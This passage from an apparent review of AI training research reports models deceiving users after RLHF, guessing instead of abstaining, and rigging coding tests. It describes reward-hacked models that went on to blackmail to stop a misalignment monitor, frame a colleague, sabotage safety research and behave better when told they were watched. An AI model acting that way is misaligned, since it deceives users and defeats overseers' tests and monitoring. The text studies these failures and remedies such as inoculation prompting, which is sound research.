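Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on these experiments but ended up questioning them in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025). When they repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model, supplied by Wen's team, already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

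This happened because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions could not be answered from the shortened stories, so the policy usually had to guess.

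The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, although Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions this. The paper doesn't explain the omission or discuss its effect.

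To test whether the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story. This required replacing Llama 2, which can read at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to distinguish exact quotations from unverified ones. They then ran the experiment again with the new model and prompts but the old restrictions on the story.

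| Model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Fell slightly, staying near 50% |
| New | Full for both | Rose to about 70% |
| New | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Stayed near chance |

With the full story, accuracy and reward rose together. Chandna and colleagues report the gain as from 49% to 72% in one place and from 36% to 70% in another, but it is large either way. The last two rows show that access to the story accounted for most of the difference in accuracy.

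The last row also complicates the researchers' argument. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and they attribute the original case entirely to the missing text. But accuracy no longer fell even when the text was still missing, so something about the new model or prompts must have prevented the fall. The treatment of quotations may be the reason, since it could have reduced the reward for invented evidence, but the researchers did not test the model and the prompts separately.

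More importantly, they did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same, and a test for falling accuracy would miss that. The repaired model still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong. Nobody has measured whether those answers became more convincing, so judges might accept a larger share of them even though accuracy improved.

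Chandna and colleagues also did not test the task-specific reward, although its reward model lacked the story too. For programming, they inspected the data and ran a few small checks but did not retrain the model under better conditions. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense code, which might explain why judges found the programs hard to read. Still, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits caused most of the programming effect.

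### How realistic the flaws were

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They never prompted or trained the model to deceive people, and an exploitable reward is not an instruction to deceive. They pointed out that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long article, as earlier research on supervising AI had done.

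The argument about hurried raters is partly right, because many raters do approve claims they haven't checked. But the judges in Wen's study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model never received any of it. In the research that supplied the human judgments for the task-specific reward, people also had help, including a tool that verified quotations. And a rater's lack of time doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the policy. Truncation may be common, but a developer who found that almost nine in ten training questions were unanswerable would normally fix the data.

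The paper also described its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline", so readers could reasonably assume that the policy and reward model had the text they needed. The reading results are better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the grader can find the right answer. In that case, training can reward little besides more persuasive arguments.

Optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people, and Chandna and colleagues accept that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. It is still unclear how large the effect is when paid raters judge the answers and the training pipeline is well built. The 24-point increase is a poor estimate of that. The 18-point increase on programming has held up better, mainly because nobody has properly retested it.

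### Shoppers who changed their minds

In *RLHS*, a later study with human participants, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features. Customers saw a list of items without those features and had to ask about the one they needed, such as 8K resolution. During training, a larger language model played the customers and rated the assistant right after each conversation.

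In simulated tests, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the value of the customers' purchases fell. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it had the feature, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0. The average score eventually became negative, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. If the aim was to help people buy what they need, training had the opposite effect.

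The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. One had been trained on immediate ratings, and the other on ratings that the simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
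| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, so a company that relied on such ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The remedy works by changing which answer has the positive advantage. Suppose no product has 8K resolution. An honest assistant admits this and gets a 3, while a dishonest one claims that a product has it and gets a 5. The average is 4, so training makes the false claim more likely. If the customer learns before rating that the product lacks the feature, the false claim might get a 1 while the honest answer still gets a 3. The average is then 2, so training favours honesty. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant promised, so the assistant can't improve its rating by making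 false promises.

The human study didn't include an untrained assistant, so it doesn't show how much harm the ordinary training did. It also used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers generated in advance. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the models before and after training on immediate ratings, which provides part of the missing comparison. When the product table listed a feature as absent, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

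The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and used the probabilities of its answers to measure its beliefs. Its beliefs changed less than its claims to customers did, so the model seems to have kept much of its knowledge of the products while reporting it less faithfully.

The shopping assistant result matters to the dispute over Wen's experiments because the assistant often had the information it needed to answer correctly, and training still pushed it towards false claims. So a rater who can't tell whether an answer is true may be enough to cause the problem, even when the model has the information. But the raters in training were simulated, and they judged the assistant before learning whether its claims were true. Real raters with access to the product table might have caught many of the false claims.

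### Asking raters easier questions

Giving raters more information helps only if they use it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how, when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge it by whichever quality stands out. It recommends asking raters to rate each quality separately, or telling them to put accuracy before fluency.

Raters may not be good at catching their own mistakes either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and they didn't notice 91% of the swaps. Asking raters to confirm their earlier choices may therefore correct very little.

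After the copying problem, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, rather than pick the best of four. Two labelers may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that each has found a real one. Researchers can also check a stated fault against the text, which makes quality control easier. Asking for faults would not have helped the shoppers, who could not find the fault until they had bought the product.

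## Rewards for correct answers that teach models to guess

A persuasive tone can sway a hurried rater, but it has no effect on a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. Such a program can still make false answers more common, because it usually scores "I don't know" (abstaining) the same as a mistake. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average.

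Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a factual question. The average reward is 0.125, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.38 |

Each error and each abstention gets the same negative advantage, but the advantages of the right answer and the four wrong ones add up to +1.13, while those of the abstentions add up to −1.13. Training therefore makes the model more likely to commit to an answer, even though four of the five answers were wrong.

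If none of the eight responses is right, every advantage is zero, so the questions on which the model most needs to abstain provide no training signal. Its behaviour on them changes anyway, because the habit of answering carries over from other questions.

### Benchmarks with the same scoring

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. On such a test, even a random date would score higher on average than abstaining, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

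Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If only correct answers earn points, the second model scores 64 to the first's 60, even though it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The exception, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented facts.

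This explains why developers who choose models by benchmark scores would tend to keep the ones that guess. It doesn't show that reward training causes the underlying errors. Kalai and colleagues trace many of those errors to pretraining, where a model can't reliably learn a fact that appears only once in the training data. They also note that RLHF and DPO have reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions.

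### Problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how abstention changes during training. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using proximal policy optimisation. In every prompt, they instructed the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0.

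They then tested the models on questions that nobody can answer: 600 math word problems from a public dataset called UMWP, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and 246 competition problems they had altered and checked. On UMWP, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less.

One altered problem describes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard. Somebody erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The problem doesn't give the first number or how many numbers there were. The trained model assumed there were 18 and answered 37. That answer fits, but so does 21, if the numbers run from 18 to 52.

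The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by deleting information from real ones or making it vague.

| Model | Abstention on UMWP, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on AMC 2023, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
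| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems. On most other mathematics tests, it fell by 5 points or less. The smallest model did not abstain reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Training with half the problems unanswerable lowered average accuracy on answerable mathematics from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

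The abstention also spread beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual questions.

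The training rewarded abstaining when a problem lacked necessary information, but not when the problem was sound and the model couldn't solve it. A model could therefore learn to spot faulty problems and still guess at hard ones. Some of the training problems that o3-mini had altered to be unanswerable also weren't properly so. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the alterations, about 13% had failed.

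### Which stage of training is responsible

Shi and colleagues counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained what was missing but left out the phrase would count as guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts caveats and requests for details as abstaining. A typical question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and a language model judges whether each response abstains. The judge's decisions matched human annotation 88% of the time.

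In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain.

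The 24% figure is only indirect evidence about the effect of rewards, since both reasoning models (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1) had learned by imitating written reasoning. The same study included a better test using Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that clear-cut rewards for right answers affect how the model handles questions that have no right answer.

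The effect may extend to tasks very different from those in training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, made models more likely to invent tool use when no suitable tool was available.

### More errors, but not always a higher error rate

A model that stops abstaining can give more wrong answers in total without becoming less accurate on the questions it attempts. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report enough data in *TruthRL* to distinguish these two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. After GRPO's rescaling, these rewards produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. They tested each model on four benchmarks, both from memory and with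 retrieved documents.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The error rate per attempt is the share of wrong answers divided by the share of questions the model attempted.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers before | After | Errors per attempt before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 61.4% | 70.6% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama, from memory | 53.1% | 63.3% | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen, with documents | 46.5% | 50.1% | 55% | 51% |
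| Llama, with documents | 54.1% | 47.7% | 59% | 48% |

Total errors rose in three of the four settings, but the error rate per attempt rose in only one, by one percentage point. Before training, Llama abstained on 14.8% of the questions it had to answer from memory. After training, it answered all of them, so right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2.

The reward targeted correct answers, and these became more common, so the loss of abstentions is a side effect. For a developer who wanted fewer false answers, though, three of these four runs would be reversals. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers can also produce this result. When Llama answered from memory, this training raised its errors to 75.2% and reduced its right answers from 32.1% to 24.8%.

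### Charging for mistakes

The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is better than abstaining when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each test question, so that a model can adjust to it. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

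With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the advantages in the group of eight become +1.98 for the right answer, −0.90 for each wrong one and +0.54 for each abstention. The advantages of the five attempts now add up to −1.62, so training favours abstaining, as it should when only one attempt in five is right. If three of the five had been right, training would have favoured answering.

When Wei and colleagues trained with this reward, Llama's wrong answers from memory fell to 20.5% of the questions, and its error rate on the questions it attempted fell to 40%. It answered 31.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.7% after training with the two-valued reward and 32.1% before training. Qwen's right answers from memory fell further, from 22.7% before training to 18.6%, and it abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions. When given documents, Llama gave more right answers than before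 training, and Qwen gave about as many.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. A reward of a for abstaining moves the threshold to (1 + a)/2. These results are for Llama with documents, on the benchmark whose training questions it had learned from:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per attempt |
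|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best. But they judge the runs by right answers minus wrong ones, the same quantity that this setting rewards. If each abstention counted for half a point, the run with a reward of 0.5 would win by about 52 to 49. The best reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

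Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 75% reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6 points. A well-calibrated model would already abstain below 50% confidence, so the higher threshold would make it give up only answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. About 63% of the answers given up were right, which is within that range, but this is a poor trade for a user who minds wrong answers only slightly more than missing ones.

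Models can also learn to abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues tried R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never gets right. On school mathematics problems outside its training data, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The untrained model had got 83.0% right, and the model trained with the penalty got 84.6%.

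Reinforcement learning can also leave a model stuck abstaining, which *KARL* (2026) calls the abstention trap. Once a model abstains in every response to a question, all the rewards in the group are equal, so GRPO has no signal to move it back towards answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

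A fixed penalty also builds one threshold into the model, although a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training with the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggested for tests. The trained model abstained more at higher thresholds. An earlier method produced nearly the same abstention rate at every threshold, so putting the threshold in the prompt isn't enough by itself.

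### Rewarding an honest estimate of confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but makes it state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues used the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, and stating 90% earns −0.27. In general, an honest estimate earns p², so the model does best by choosing its likeliest answer and reporting the true odds.

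With a logarithmic penalty, the reward would favour deliberate mistakes. An honest answer stating 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, but the model could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

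| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness improved calibration on HotpotQA, the training task, but worsened it on other tasks. This is probably because the model was very confident from the start, and its accuracy rose towards that confidence on HotpotQA but hardly changed elsewhere.

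The Brier reward nearly removed the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but responses grew from 92 tokens to 249 because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the error was 0.09. On other datasets the error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The model also still guesses under this reward, but it labels its guesses, which helps if users see the labels and act on them.

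### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer evidence is mixed. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) reviews a comparison of 12 reasoning models with their counterparts. All four models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved on both sets of factual questions, while all three with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them, TriviaQA. According to the review, the data, rewards and training methods changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one.

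Anthropic's reports on its Claude models don't show a steady trend. In June 2026, it reported markedly fewer hallucinations in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. In July, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the additional answers were wrong. These reports compare finished models, so they can't show whether a reward for correctness caused the differences.

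A model that often declines to answer can also make few errors in total but still get a fairly high share of its attempts wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic report, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to only 12.1% of a set of difficult multilingual questions. But it answered "Unsure" to 55.2%, so about 27% of its attempts were wrong.

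The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on rewards. Beam's developers first taught the model to abstain some of the time, because GRPO can't reinforce a response that never appears. They then gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Under GRPO, these rewards produce the same advantages as 1, 0 and −1. To teach abstention, they chose questions on which the model sometimes abstained and sometimes answered wrongly.

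Before this training, longer reasoning often made the model less cautious. It gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. After the training, that share fell to 12%, while accuracy on questions the model was known to be able to answer stayed roughly the same.

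## Cheating on coding tests and the wider misconduct that can follow

Checking a program is harder than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Each test compares the program's output on one input with the expected output, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. It can also pass without doing the task at all, because the submitted code often runs in the same environment as the tests and may be able to interfere with them. Developers reward a model for passing tests because they want working code, but the model gets the same reward if its code rigs the tests.

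Hard problems make this worse. Suppose GRPO samples 16 programs for a problem that the model can't solve. Fifteen fail without cheating, and one rigs the tests and gets a reward of 1. That program gets the same large advantage as a lone correct answer would, so training reinforces only the cheating.

Wong, Engels and Nanda showed in *Steering RL Training* that a model can find a loophole without being told about it. They trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles, with a prompt that mentioned in passing how a program would test the code. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat 0.09% of the time. It discovered the loophole in every training run, usually after 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. Models trained with the loophole closed almost never cheated.

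In another 14% of cases, the trained models solved the problem correctly but also tampered with the tests. Towards the end of some runs, training meant to improve the models' code had begun to make them cheat instead of solving problems they could solve.

Telling the model not to cheat helps only a little. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that four more open models learned to cheat under similar training. They also found that telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

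### From cheating to other misconduct

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model began giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. If learning to cheat on tests has the same effect, a developer who only wanted better code could end up with a model that behaves worse in general.

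Anthropic reported later that year that this had happened in its own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise the finding that models that discovered how to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, add that the misconduct included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments without Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training, so both teams tried to reproduce the effect with open models.

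Because a model uses the same weights for every task, rewarding it for cheating on coding tests is likely to affect its behaviour elsewhere, but this doesn't explain why the effect would be misconduct. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links this kind of cheating with bad behaviour in general. If so, rewarding a model for cheating might also make it act more like the sort of character who cheats.

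In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain how far such a change spreads. They propose that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when no prompt asks for another role, and that this persona also influences how the model behaves in other roles. Training that alters the default persona should therefore affect many situations, while training that alters a role further from the default should have only local effects.

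To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models across four behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models. They measured how much more often each model showed the trained behaviour under its training prompt than under other prompts. The gap tended to be larger when the training prompt had put the model in a state further from its default (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

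They also changed the distance directly by first training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then teaching it to cheat on code under the same prompt. Without the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others, but adding the step eliminated the difference. This is good evidence about how one behaviour spreads between prompts, but it doesn't show that cheating leads to other kinds of misconduct.

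### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

Golechha, Black and Bloom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They trained four open models on competition programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. The models were two sizes of Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI. In the first setting, the system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most of the three strengths of KL penalty they tried.

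For the second setting, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes, such as invented news articles and blog posts, instead of mentioning the loopholes in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. All four models learned to cheat in a third setting, which combined the documents with the prompt because of a configuration mistake.

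The researchers then gave the models six tests of misconduct unrelated to the coding problems. Two of them produced most of the signal. Jose and Stastny, who used versions of the same two tests, describe them in detail. In the first, the model learns that a company may soon install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In the second, the model is an assistant at a trading firm that will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to frame a manager.

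These are the rates of misconduct in the runs that the Institute's researchers singled out. The first three rows show runs without a KL penalty.

| Setting and model | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden in the prompt, Olmo 7B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Forbidden in the prompt, Olmo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
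| Forbidden in the prompt, GPT-OSS 20B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Both, Olmo 7B, first run | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2% | 44% | 10.1% |
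| Both, Olmo 7B, second run | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% | 14.8% |
| Both, Olmo 32B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3% | 16% | 5.6% |
| Both, GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 2.3% |

In every row, the four listed rates add up to six times the average, apart from rounding, so the rates on the other two tests must have been close to zero. In the run where the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, that test accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. That rate is alarming, but the failure is much narrower than the term "broad misconduct" suggests.

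Some of these rates might have been high without any cheating, so the researchers also trained baseline models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. When the prompt forbade cheating, most models that learned to cheat misbehaved more than their baselines on both the monitor and colleague tests, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly differed from its baseline. In the document setting, Olmo 32B's average misconduct was significantly above its baseline. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker, despite its higher rates, because its baseline had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. On framing a colleague alone, the increase was significant for both Olmo models. In the combined setting, average misconduct rose significantly for three of the models and fell significantly for GPT-OSS 120B.

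The documents alone increased misconduct in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this increase in its own model.

The rates also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The Institute's researchers found that the original grading sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misconduct, so they switched to a stricter grader that flagged only clear ill intent. For most runs, they hand-picked a version of the model from just after cheating peaked. They also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done with other models, and its average misconduct rate rose by only about 4 percentage points. Modest averages may therefore be normal for open models on these tests.

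The tests may miss some misconduct. A cheating Olmo 32B misbehaved less when the researchers told it that someone was evaluating it, and this reduced misconduct more than telling it to behave well did. The differences were small, and the researchers tried this on only one cheating model.

### A second replication, with permission to cheat

Jose and Stastny, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got a clearer result. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A correct program would fail these tests, so the model could pass them reliably only by cheating. As in the Institute's first setting, the system prompt described ways to cheat.

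Each condition had five models, because results can differ a lot between runs. Each model's misconduct score was the average of ten measures: the monitor and colleague tests, and eight kinds of misconduct that a judge model looked for in simulated conversations. Misconduct rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

In another set of runs, the prompt also told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models learned to cheat too, but when evaluated without that prompt, their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never cheated.

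In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers ask for or permit an unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Two groups introduced it in 2025, one in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, gave a simple demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every training prompt. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals.

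### Why permission might help where prohibition fails

Forbidding cheating in the prompt doesn't change the reward, so a program that cheats and passes gets the same advantage as it would have without the prohibition. Training then reinforces disobedience as well as cheating, which is arguably worse than reinforcing cheating alone. If the prompt permits cheating, the same program does what the user asked. On this view, inoculation works because the model doesn't learn to disobey.

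In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher on one of the original projects described starting with this theory and later giving it up. The researcher came to think that the prompt works by making the model's behavior worse than the behavior in the training examples. On this view, training doesn't need to strengthen the "reward hacking persona" because the prompt already produces it.

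Suppose, for example, that a model cheats on 1 program in 16 when the prompt forbids it and on 12 in 16 when the prompt allows it, and that training continues until it always cheats. By the formula used earlier for the GPT-2 run, this requires a KL divergence of at least log 16, or 2.8, if the prompt forbids cheating, but only log(16/12), or 0.29, if the prompt allows it. The permissive prompt already accounts for most of the cheating, so training needs to change the weights less, and removing the prompt should remove much of the behaviour.

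Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second theory in *Inoculation Adapters*. They replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attached it while fine-tuning the model on a task, then removed it. An adapter contains no permission or explanation of the situation, but it still kept the model from learning much of the unwanted behaviour. Permission therefore can't be essential, though it may still contribute when the inoculation is a prompt.

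### The effect of any fixed prompt

A competing explanation is that the wording matters less than it seems to. If every training example begins with the same text, a model may learn to show the trained behaviour only after that text. Removing the text would then weaken the behaviour, even if the text had nothing to do with it.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by repeating seven earlier experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most experiments, at least some of these prompts reduced some of the trained behaviours, and a few worked as well as real inoculation prompts. But in the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts did not suppress either habit.

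Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behaviour as well. In one experiment, Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer playfully in French, but inoculated it only against playfulness. The model also lost much of its French. When they used thousands of wordings of the inoculation prompt, most of the French came back. But in other experiments, varying the wording also brought back the unwanted behaviour. In models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, it removed most of the inoculation's protection against wider misconduct.

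That result could mean that the original protection came mostly from the fixed wording, or that the varied prompts were worse at inoculating. Riché and Warncke can't say how much each contributed, and they used mostly small models with one run per data point. They still believe that when inoculation works well, it mainly has a real effect on the behaviour it names.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also supports that belief. In its tests on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that called for the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the prompt were only a trigger, putting it back should have brought the misconduct back in full.

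### Conflicting results on inoculation

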